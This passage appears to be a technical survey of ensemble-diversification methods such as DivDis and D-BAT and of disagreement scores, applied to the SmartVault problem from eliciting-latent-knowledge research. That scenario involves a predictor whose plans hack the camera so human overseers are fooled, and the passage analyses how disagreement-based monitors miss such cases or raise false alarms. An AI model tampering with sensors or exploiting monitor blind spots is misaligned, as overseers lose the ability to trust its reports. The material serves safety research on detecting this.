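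A new random seed changes a network's starting weights but not which feature is simpler. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, measured the consequence on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. They removed every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. An ensemble of two independently trained networks then had a worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background, of 34.8 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Using some extra labels to pick the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0 percent, since neither had learned to recognise the birds reliably.

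The same could happen in the SmartVault. The predictor forecasts footage, so what the camera shows may be easier to read from its state than where the diamond is. If so, every training run could return *c*, and the members would all output "yes" when the camera is hacked.

The usual loss for a linear classifier, combined with a penalty on large weights, has exactly one minimum, so every training run that converges returns the same linear probe, whatever the seed. Small nonlinear translators can differ from run to run, but not always by much. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied several small classifiers attached to one frozen network, which is close to having several probes read the same layer. These classifiers receive the same features, labels and loss, so they can end up computing nearly the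 same function even if their weights differ. Anumasa and colleagues call this diversity collapse.

### One network with several heads

Lee and colleagues' remedy is DivDis, a method they presented at ICLR in 2023. It needs labelled data, plus unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model. For the SmartVault, the labelled data would be states with accurate cameras, and the unlabelled data would also include some states with hacked cameras.

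The model has a shared backbone and several heads. The backbone is a network that turns each input into a list of features, and each head is a small classifier that turns those features into an answer. Training shapes the heads in three ways at once.

Lee and colleagues train each head to fit the labels with its own cross-entropy loss, which is high when the head gives the correct answer a low probability. One head's correct answers therefore can't make up for another's mistakes.

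The heads also have to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled data. For each pair of heads, the training procedure estimates how often each combination of answers occurs, such as "yes" from one and "no" from the other. It compares this with how often the combination would occur if the answers were unrelated. The difference is the mutual information:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

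where $\hat y_i$ is the answer of head $f_i$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The mutual information is zero if knowing one head's answer is no help in guessing the other's. For yes-or-no questions it can reach one bit, when one answer completely determines the other.

A head could make this term zero by giving the same answer to every unlabelled input, because a constant is independent of everything. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y))$, discourages that. It penalises a head if its overall rate of "yes" answers on the unlabelled data is far from an expected rate $p(y)$, which people can take from the labelled data. The full objective is

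$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two extra terms.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a toy task with points in a square. The labelled points filled two opposite quadrants, so either a vertical or a horizontal line could separate the classes perfectly. Early in training, the two heads learned similar lines. They then drifted apart until one classified points by horizontal position and the other by vertical position. With 20 linear heads, the lines covered the version space, the full range of lines that fit the labels.

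### Independent answers or opposite answers

Lee and colleagues object to simply rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers, because a head can do this without using any new feature. Suppose every unlabelled state comes from a vault with repainted walls. A translator could agree with *c* when the walls have their old colour and contradict it when they have the new one. It would then fit every label and contradict *c* on every unlabelled state without containing any information about the diamond. An ensemble of this translator and *c* would then raise an alarm at every repainted wall and miss a hacked camera in a vault with the old paint. DivDis would penalise the pair because each one's answer determines the other's on the unlabelled data, which makes their mutual information as high as possible.

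Pagliardini and colleagues do reward opposite answers. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), trains members one after another, because they found training both at once unstable. The first member is an ordinary network. The second has to fit the labels while keeping the following term low on the unlabelled data:

$$-\log\big(p_1(\text{no})\,p_2(\text{yes}) + p_1(\text{yes})\,p_2(\text{no})\big),$$

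where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two members assign to each answer. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.9, the term is about 1.7. If one gives "yes" 0.9 and the other gives "no" 0.9, it falls to about 0.2.

They prove that this works in a setting with the same structure as the two-bit vault. Two features always match in the labelled data but always differ in the unlabelled data, and the first member uses only one of them. The best second member then uses only the other. If the first member is the human simulator *c*, the second is the direct translator *d*.

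Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. In a version of the toy task where the unlabelled points lie only in the two disputed quadrants, the horizontal and vertical classifiers always contradict each other, so their mutual information is at its maximum. Minimising it therefore picks a diagonal line instead of the correct vertical one. But in Lee and colleagues' version, the unlabelled points covered all four quadrants. The table shows how much the choice of unlabelled points matters in the two-bit vault. Its "mixed" set contains all four states equally often, and its "camera wrong" set contains only hacked cameras and missed diamonds, in equal numbers.

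| Pair of translators | Mixed: how often they differ | Mixed: mutual information | Camera wrong: how often they differ | Camera wrong: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* with *c* | 50% | 0 bits | 100% | 1 bit |
| "*d and c*" with "*d or c*" | 50% | 0.12 bits | 100% | 0 bits |
| *d* with "*d and c*" | 25% | 0.31 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| *d* with a copy of itself | 0% | 1 bit | 0% | 1 bit |

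On the mixed set, minimising mutual information selects the pair *d* and *c*. When the camera is always wrong, that pair gets the same penalty as two identical translators.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined this dependence systematically in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They describe an unlabelled set by its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the misleading feature predicts the correct label. For the human simulator, this is the share of states in which the camera is accurate. They prove for the toy task that D-BAT finds the correct classifier at a ratio of 0, while a version of DivDis that trains members in sequence finds it at 0.5. At 0.5, D-BAT's second member contradicts the first everywhere, even where this makes its labels wrong.

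Networks trained on images followed the same pattern. Benoit and colleagues joined pictures of a 0 or a 1 to photographs of cars or trucks, with the digit as the misleading feature. Moving away from a method's best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The loss was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to name the hair colour and the misleading feature was gender. D-BAT scored 84.6 percent at a ratio of 0 and 82.8 percent at 0.5, and the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8 and 86.1 percent at the same ratios.

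Neither ideal ratio is likely to occur naturally in the SmartVault. If two members each output "yes" half the time, independence requires them to differ on half of the unlabelled states. If only a tenth of those states involve hacked cameras, the members must also differ on many harmless states, which causes false alarms. ACE, a 2025 method, requires disagreement on only part of the unlabelled set.

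### Choosing a head by labelling what the heads dispute

DivDis's second stage uses a few labels to choose one head. For each unlabelled input $x$, Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the heads' outputs, $\sum_{i \ne j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$. They label the inputs with the highest totals and keep the head that gets the most right. In the vault, heads that had learned *d* and *c* would differ most on states where the camera is wrong. Someone could open the vault in one such case and see which head was correct.

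Labelling random inputs also works but wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that $m = 2(\ln 2N - \ln\delta)/\Delta^2$ random labels are enough to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 36 labels. In their experiment with joined digits and vehicles, one label was enough when they chose the input the heads disagreed on most, and 32 were enough when they chose inputs at random.

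A third option requires no new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of a picture each head relied on. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew which mattered could choose between them. This would be harder for a vault owner, because people can't inspect a list of activations the way they can inspect a picture. An ensemble used only as a warning system can skip the choice and keep every head.

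### Results from 2022

Lee and colleagues' early experiments with DivDis used image and text classifiers rather than translators. On the Waterbirds task where the background predicted every training label, DivDis reached 82.4 percent worst-group accuracy, against 34.8 percent for the plain ensemble. The gain came from the unlabelled pictures, which included birds on the unusual backgrounds. Without the term that controls how often each head gives each answer, DivDis scored 77.5 percent. On a language task where words such as "never" and "nobody" predicted the label, DivDis scored 71.5 percent on the worst group, against 22.8 percent for an ordinary network.

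DivDis also needed few labels. Lee and colleagues compared it with two other ways of using extra labelled examples from the new setting, adding them to the training data and retraining only the network's last layer on them. On this Waterbirds task and a similar one with celebrity photographs, DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128. Once the two heads represent the two plausible rules, labels are needed only to choose between them.

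The shift in Camelyon17, a large collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, comes from differences between hospitals rather than an artificial correlation. DivDis scored 90.4 percent on a hospital absent from the training data. Lee and colleagues compared it with other methods that could also use unlabelled images, and the best of these scored 86.7 percent.

DivDis did worst on the ordinary version of the celebrity task, where gender predicts hair colour only most of the time. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0 percent. JTT, a method that gives extra weight to training examples a first network misclassified, scored 81.1 percent when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6 percent when tuned on average accuracy. The imperfect correlation does not explain DivDis's poor result by itself, because DivDis reached 85.6 percent on ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is also imperfect,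 about level with JTT. On versions of the celebrity data where the misleading feature predicted the label perfectly, DivDis scored between 67 and 86 percent.

Gains were also small on a medical dataset with a naturally occurring shortcut. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of the condition. For patients who had no drain, Lee and colleagues found that a classifier ranked someone with a collapsed lung above someone without one 71.7 percent of the time with ordinary training and 73.7 percent with DivDis.

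D-BAT's record is similarly mixed. On the coloured digits, Pagliardini and colleagues' best member reached 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 12.3 percent for an ordinary network. Accuracy rose from 80.3 to 93.1 percent on Camelyon17, but only from 50.4 to 51.1 percent on a set of 65 kinds of household and office objects. They also tested ensembles of four networks on photographs of unfamiliar things, which is more direct evidence for a warning system than accuracy is. Deep ensembles gave many answers with probabilities above 0.9, whereas most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7.

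### Members with different gradients

Another approach compares how the members depend on their inputs instead of what they answer. Teney and colleagues proposed it in 2021. A classifier's gradient shows which changes to its input features would raise its score the most. As Pagliardini and colleagues describe it, the method adds a penalty whenever two members' gradients point in similar directions,

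$$\nabla_h g_1(x) \cdot \nabla_h g_2(x),$$

where $h$ is the list of features that both members receive for input $x$, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are their top scores. The penalty pushes the gradients towards being orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. According to Benoit and colleagues, the method computes this at the labelled training points, so it does not need to know how the members answer on unlabelled data.

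A linear probe's gradient is its list of weights. In the two-bit vault, *d* has weights (1, 0) and *c* has weights (0, 1), so they are orthogonal, as one would want. But "*d and c*" and "*d or c*" both have weights (1, 1) and differ only in their thresholds, so their gradients are parallel even though they disagree on both unlabelled states. If the predictor stores a copy of the camera bit in another part of its state, two probes that each read a different copy have orthogonal weights but always give the same answer.

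Pagliardini and colleagues suspect something like the second problem, because a network's gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while still encoding the same information. In their tests of the method, pairs of members did not reliably pick up both features in the data. Lee and colleagues' version scored 33.4 percent on the Waterbirds task, about the same as a plain ensemble. On a task with four equally predictive features, their rerun with 16 members matched or beat DivDis with 4 heads at low resolution, but learned only the easiest feature at double the resolution. Both groups developed competing methods. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient method outperforms DivDis on the original four-feature task when the ensemble has up to 96 members.

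### Differences that carry no information

Members can differ widely without any of them being useful. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $N$ unlabelled inputs (where $N$ allows a certain construction from coding theory), there can be $2N-1$ classifiers that all fit the labels, disagree pairwise on at least half of the inputs, and are each right on at most half. In the vault, the translators *c*, "*d and c*" and "*d or c*" satisfy all of these conditions for $N = 2$, where the inputs are the hacked camera and the missed diamond.

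This is a more serious problem for someone who wants one accurate translator than for someone who wants a warning. Those three translators disagree on both unlabelled states, so an owner who uses all three still gets an alarm. The full construction always raises an alarm on an unlabelled state, because some members are right and some are wrong on every one, but that includes every harmless unlabelled state.

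Independence does not rule out meaningless differences either. Suppose again that all the unlabelled states have repainted walls, and that a lamp in the vault is on in half of them, regardless of what the camera shows. A member could follow *c* under the old paint and output "yes" under the new paint exactly when the lamp is on. Its answers on the unlabelled states would be independent of *c*'s. More generally, Pagliardini and colleagues report that a D-BAT network that can easily tell labelled from unlabelled inputs can learn to disagree on the unlabelled ones without using a new feature for the task. They had to use weights on the disagreement term from 1 down to one millionth, partly because larger networks found such shortcuts more easily.

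The network's tendency to learn some functions over others, which depends on its architecture and any earlier training, usually prevents this. Benoit and colleagues tested several architectures and kinds of earlier training on Waterbirds and on the household and office objects. Moving from the best choice to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no choice was best on both datasets. The best choice also depends on the unlabelled data. In an experiment with D-BAT, a simple network reached 89.2 percent accuracy and a convolutional network 56.7 percent with one unlabelled set. With another unlabelled set and the same labelled data, they reached 55.4 and 77.0 percent. The layer a translator reads and the form it takes may matter just as much.

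Adding members did not help. On Waterbirds, going from two members to five left D-BAT at 57.1 percent and DivDis at around 50 percent. With 64 heads, DivDis got worse. Lee and colleagues saw an improvement from two heads to four, but their task had four separate features to find.

The training loss also affects how members differ. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies ensembles whose members share a single loss, computed on their average prediction. If the correct value is 10, two members that both predict 10 have no error. If one moves up to 15 and the other down to 5, the average is still 10 and the shared loss is still zero. The members look very diverse, but their difference carries no information about the input. The paper calls this learner collusion. In a warning system, it would cause large disagreement on ordinary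 states.

As training moved towards a fully shared loss, the spread between ensemble members rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own error. On four regression datasets, subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half of that spread. Leaving out some members at random made the predictions much worse, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, five jointly trained networks reached 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 68.1 percent for five trained independently.

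DivDis also trains its heads together, but each head has its own loss on the labelled data, so two heads cannot cancel each other's mistakes there. Jeffares and colleagues did not test the DivDis objective. On unlabelled states, no label penalises a wrong answer, so the heads can still differ in uninformative ways, as in the lamp example.

### Unlabelled states of the problematic kind

Both DivDis and D-BAT depend on unlabelled examples for which the misleading feature and the correct one predict different labels. If every unlabelled state in the SmartVault has an accurate camera, *d* and *c* give the same answer on all of them, and no penalty on their answers can distinguish them. Benoit and colleagues observed this failure in the task with digits and vehicles, where the accuracy of both methods fell to chance as the spurious ratio approached 1.

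The owner could record the predictor's internal state for many candidate plans, including ones too complicated to follow, and train the members to differ on those states without knowing which involve a hacked camera. This is the main attraction of the approach, because footage from a hacked camera cannot provide the label. But if only one recorded plan in a thousand involves a hacked camera, the spurious ratio is 0.999. The owner cannot fix this by selecting more plans with hacked cameras, since that would amount to labelling them. At most, the owner could record more plans that look suspicious for other reasons, such as unusual commands to the actuators.

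A later hack may also differ from every one in the recorded set. Pagliardini and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by changing the unlabelled data but not the test data. When the unlabelled pictures joined digits to photographs of animals and other things instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT's accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3 to 58.0 percent (guessing gives 50). On Camelyon17, taking the unlabelled images from a different hospital than the test images lowered accuracy from 93.1 to 88.8 percent, still above the 80.3 percent that an ordinary network reached. Disagreement learned on one kind of unusual input can therefore carry over to another, but how much carries over varies widely.

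Some researchers have tried to make the unusual inputs from the labelled ones. In a two-dimensional example, Pagliardini and colleagues searched for a small change to each labelled point that would make the members disagree. They report that this fails for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, because there is nearly always some tiny, meaningless change that produces disagreement.

Anumasa and colleagues (2026) train on satellite photographs, about 30 percent of which they blur, using a type of network designed for low-power hardware. All heads are trained to classify the clear images correctly and to give different probabilities on the blurred ones. Three frozen networks with five heads each matched or beat five complete networks at detecting unfamiliar images on two test collections, with about 38 percent fewer parameters.

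Blurring was chosen by testing several kinds of image distortion on five independently trained networks for one that produced strong disagreement while preserving the coarse layout of the scene. If all the independently trained translators had learned *c*, they would agree about a hacked camera, so it would not pass such a test. Distorting the activations from a vault with an accurate camera also might not produce a state in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it.

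## From differing answers to a warning: scores, thresholds and false alarms

To use an ensemble as an alarm, the SmartVault's owner must turn the members' answers on each state into a single number, the disagreement score. The owner must also choose a threshold, the highest score that does not set off the alarm.

### Four disagreement scores

Suppose the ensemble has $K$ members, member $k$ assigns probability $p_k$ to "yes", and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$. The simplest score is the share of dissenting votes, which is the fraction of members whose more probable answer differs from the majority's. The variance, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2$, also depends on how confident the members are. The largest pairwise gap is the highest $p_k$ minus the lowest.

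The fourth score, mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k h(p_k), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $h$ measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 0 if the answer is certain and 1 if $p$ is 0.5. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this score to choose which examples to label next. The score is high here when the members disagree about a single state. DivDis also uses mutual information, but it compares two heads' answers across many states, so a high value means that one head is redundant.

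| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Dissenting votes | Variance | Largest gap | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 50% | 0.203 | 0.90 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 50% | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.01 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | no clear vote | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| nine at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 10% | 0.073 | 0.90 | 0.30 bits |

Counting votes gives the pair at 0.55 and 0.45 the same score as the pair at 0.95 and 0.05, although 0.55 and 0.45 barely differ. The other scores are different for the two pairs.

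The scores also differ in how much weight they give a single member that disagrees with the rest, which may be the only member that is right. If 99 members give "yes" a probability of 0.95 and one gives it 0.05, the mutual information is only 0.04 bits, while the largest gap between two members is still 0.90. The gap therefore suits an owner who wants an alarm whenever any member disagrees, but one badly trained member can set it off.

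*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar score for questions with many possible answers. The Predictive Diversity Score takes the highest probability any ensemble member assigns to each answer and adds these up (the published formula also divides by the number of answers). If every member is certain, the sum is the number of different answers they give. For a yes-or-no question, the sum is one plus the largest gap between any two members' probabilities of "yes".

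### Lack of knowledge and noise

If two members predict 0.95 and 0.05, their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits. If both members predict 0.5, the average is the same, but each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. A score based only on the average prediction would be the same in both cases.

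The two cases differ in how much the owner would learn from a new label. Suppose the owner thinks the two members are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the members are at 0.95 and 0.05 and someone opens the vault and finds the diamond, the first member becomes 95 percent likely to be the right one. That leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the label has supplied 0.71 bits. Houlsby and colleagues use the general form of this equivalence, in which the score is the amount by which a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is correct. If both members are at 0.5, as well-trained translators would be for the thief who tosses a coin, either outcome fits both equally well, so opening the vault gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

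A mutual information of 0 does not prove that the outcome is random, though. Two members can both output 0.5 because neither has learned to read the diamond's position. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that imitate engineering simulations. These simulations always give the same result for the same input, so noise cannot explain the networks' remaining errors. For one of their methods, which estimates these errors separately, Tangsali and colleagues therefore interpret them as shortcomings of the model. In the SmartVault, too, the predictor's state usually determines where the diamond is. If every member still outputs a probability near 0.5, the owner has reason to worry even though the members agree, so it makes sense to monitor the average prediction as well as the disagreement.

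### Setting the threshold

The usual way to set a threshold is to compute scores on labelled states not used to train the members. The labels confirm that the owner's chosen translator is right on these states, so any alarm there is false. Scores on the training examples would be misleadingly low because training has already pushed the members to agree on them.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold with a standard method called inductive conformal prediction. The method sorts the $n$ held-out scores from lowest to highest. To let a share $\alpha$ of familiar states pass without an alarm, it sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil (n+1)\alpha \rceil$. With 999 held-out states and $\alpha = 0.99$, this is the 990th lowest score, and a new familiar state has at most a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm. With fewer than 99 held-out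 states at the same $\alpha$, the position is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

The guarantee requires the new state and the held-out states to be exchangeable, as they would be if all were independent draws from one distribution. This condition fails outside the training region. If every held-out vault has walls of the same colour, the measured rate cannot be used to predict how often the members will disagree after someone repaints the walls. Yu and colleagues note the same limit for robots, where a new control policy can take the robot into situations that the calibration data did not cover.

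Even in the training region, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A random score would also meet it, with false alarms on 1 percent of familiar states, but would detect only 1 percent of breakdowns.

### When breakdowns are rare

Suppose the translator breaks down on 1 state in 10,000, and the alarm sounds on 90 percent of the breakdowns and 1 percent of the other states. In a million states, it sounds on 90 of the 100 breakdowns and on 9,999 of the 999,900 states where nothing is wrong. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 percent, indicate a real breakdown.

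Better detection would hardly change this. Even if the alarm caught all 100 breakdowns, slightly less than 1 percent of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or 1 state in 11,000. The conformal recipe would then need about 11,000 held-out states to set the threshold. If new paint or some other change raised the false-alarm rate to 20 percent, only 1 alarm in about 2,200 would be real.

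How useful such an alarm is depends on what people do when it sounds. An inspector who opened the vault after every alarm would find one breakdown in about 112 checks, compared with one in 10,000 for random checks. That could be a good use of the inspector's time. If the alarm automatically blocked plans, it would also block 1 percent of the harmless ones.

### Where false alarms come from

One source of false alarms is harmless novelty, a change that was absent from the members' training but doesn't affect the right answer, such as the repainted wall. When Anumasa and colleagues tested image distortions on independently trained networks, average mutual information rose from 0.023 on clear satellite photographs to 0.263 under medium blur and 0.288 under strong blur. Blurring a photograph does not change what kind of land it shows, although it may cause some of the networks to misclassify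 it. The effect varies with the type of change. Medium blur raised the entropy of the average prediction from 0.076 to 0.707, but rotating the photographs by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.104.

Yu and colleagues saw what may be the same problem on a real robot. They trained models on an hour of collision-free driving to predict the effects of steering commands, then used disagreement among the models to reject risky commands from a random driver. This ensemble filter rejected 54 percent of the commands, yet the robot stayed safe in only 15 percent of trials. A filter that used a learned model of the training data's distribution rejected 34 percent and kept the robot safe in 90 percent of trials. Yu and colleagues attribute the ensemble filter's frequent rejections to changes in the scene, which can make the models disagree about the camera images regardless of the steering. The comparison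 is imperfect because the ensemble filter also predicted many steps ahead, and some of the random driver's commands should have been rejected.

Poorly trained translators cause false alarms even on familiar states. Suppose five translators are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently. All five agree on only 59 percent of familiar states, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement sounds on the other 41 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, each translator would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time.

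Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, found a related problem when they attached ten small classifiers to a fairly weak image network (about 81 percent accuracy). A penalty that made the classifiers' internal activations less similar raised the variance of their predictions on familiar images more than a hundredfold, but their disagreement was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than disagreement among classifiers whose weights alone were pushed apart.

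Members trained to differ can also disagree because of the training objective. Rubinstein and colleagues trained five classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and rewarded them for disagreeing on difficult training examples. In the version that best detected corrupted photographs, the five classifiers nearly always gave five different answers, even on ordinary photographs. Their accuracy was 1.0 percent. The number of different answers couldn't be used to detect corrupted photographs, because it was almost always at its maximum on ordinary ones too.

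### Comparing with forced disagreement

The probabilities still carried some information about corruption. In this version, the average diversity score rose from 3.98 on ordinary photographs to 4.16 on lightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. Since such an ensemble disagrees even on ordinary photographs, its owner should compare each new score with its scores on fresh familiar states, as the conformal recipe does, instead of treating any disagreement as a warning.

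This comparison is not enough if the members were rewarded for differing on the states the owner now wants to test, because training may have raised the scores on those states but not on the familiar ones. A fairer comparison would use some labelled states as a control. The owner would hide their labels and train the members to differ on them just as on the new states. If the members then disagreed on 30 percent of the control states and 35 percent of the new ones, most of the disagreement on the new states would come from the training objective.

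In the two-bit vault, the remaining labels would determine the members' answers on control states with an accurate camera, so the baseline disagreement would be zero. The same training could make two members differ on every state with a hacked camera. Comparing that disagreement with the baseline would reveal a real gap in the labels, but it would not show whether a new situation is harmless, since training could also force disagreement about a repainted wall.

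### How well disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test disagreement scores by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the unfamiliar ones get higher scores. The AUROC summarizes the result as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet with corrupted photographs and two collections, iNaturalist and OpenImages, whose contents do not belong to any ImageNet category. For ensembles, they trained only the last two layers of an existing network. Their figures for five-member ensembles and a single network are:

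| Detector | Light corruption | Heavy corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, low confidence | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Plain ensemble, low average confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Plain ensemble, diversity score | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| D-BAT ensemble, diversity score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Rubinstein and colleagues' ensemble, diversity score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

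Disagreement in the plain ensemble was much less useful than the confidence of a single network. Training the members to differ made disagreement competitive, and the new method had the highest figure in every column. But its results for corruption come from the version with 1.0 percent accuracy, and its results for iNaturalist and OpenImages come from a different version with 82.9 percent accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues chose each version by its detection performance on that type of shift, which probably inflates the figures. The version of D-BAT they tested did almost as well on iNaturalist and OpenImages, with 85.2 percent accuracy.

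Gillis and colleagues' main experiment is closer to an ensemble of probes. They attached 32 small classifiers to one frozen image network and measured disagreement with mutual information. On unfamiliar images that were fairly similar to the training images, plain linear classifiers had an AUROC of 0.812, and classifiers trained to have less similar activations reached 0.858. On very different images, the figures were 0.858 and 0.912. Too strong a penalty on similarity lowered the ensemble's figures to 0.765 and 0.833. The network's own confidence, which comes from a single classifier, scored 0.859 and 0.909, about the same as the best ensemble. Distance to the nearest training examples in the network's activations worked better than either, at 0.887 and 0.934.

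The gain from dissimilar activations also did not carry over to text. Using a small frozen language model and newsgroup posts, Gillis and colleagues found that pushing the classifiers' weights apart still helped, but pushing their activations apart gave no further advantage. They attribute this to the language model's weaker features. The result is relevant to concept translators because they often read a language model's activations directly.

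A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold its owner would use. A common test sets the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar inputs raise a false alarm, then counts how many unfamiliar inputs go undetected. The plain linear classifiers missed 90 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. Anumasa and colleagues used satellite photographs to compare three networks with five heads each against five complete networks, using mutual information for both. On one collection, the multi-headed networks had a higher AUROC, 0.960 against 0.952, but missed 25.8 percent of the unfamiliar images at this threshold, compared with 22.4 percent for the complete networks.

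### Unfamiliar inputs and invalid translations

These tests count an alarm as correct whenever the input is unfamiliar, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments, a single network classified 75.6 percent of the lightly corrupted photographs correctly, compared with 85.4 percent of ordinary ones. For someone who wants to know when a translation is invalid, alarms on those correctly classified photographs would be false. But on iNaturalist, none of the available labels applies, so every alarm is correct.

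Tangsali and colleagues' car simulations show that an unfamiliar input need not increase errors. They trained five networks on fastbacks, cars with one type of sloping rear, then tested them on new fastbacks and two other body styles. The ensemble's average relative error in surface pressure was 0.208 on the new fastbacks and 0.213 on notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and its error in drag was lower on the notchbacks. On estate cars, the pressure error rose to 0.280. An alarm for every unfamiliar body style would have flagged both the notchbacks and the estate cars. Tangsali and colleagues also point out that measuring ensemble disagreement involves no direct comparison with the training inputs, so disagreement need not rise on unfamiliar ones.

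*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors confuse uncertainty about the label with whether an input comes from a different distribution. Some familiar ImageNet photographs have several valid labels because they contain several objects. Uncertainty scores separated these from photographs of unfamiliar things with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Mutual information should in principle subtract the uncertainty caused by several valid labels, but these measurements used single networks' predictions. Across 14 image models, single-network uncertainty scores missed on average more than 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

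For a concept translator, some of these misses would be harmless. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, the uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95 percent of examples from SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and labels, so the classifier's answers may still be valid. The scores also missed more than 92 percent of examples from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Those misses matter because MNLI's three labels do not fit that task.

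Translations can also become invalid on states that a detector treats as familiar. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and a detector based on distance in its features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated vehicle near an obstacle. Their model underestimated the effect of unusual steering, so its wrong predictions resembled ordinary driving. As the steering moved further from the demonstrated commands, the ensemble's members sometimes disagreed less even as the error grew.

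Li and colleagues extend their criticism to ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this with a single linear layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. To estimate the uncertainty in its weights, they used a Gaussian approximation instead of an ensemble. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

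Whether this loss is a problem for a concept translator depends on why the uncertainty disappeared. If the extra labels have ruled out every wrong translator, the remaining one is also right on unfamiliar states, and no alarm is needed. In the two-bit vault, more labels from accurate cameras would never distinguish *d* from *c*, because both fit all of them. The members may still all learn *c*, and disagreement can also shrink as models grow larger. In either case, the lack of disagreement would not show that the labels had settled the answer.

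## Ensembles of reporters for eliciting latent knowledge

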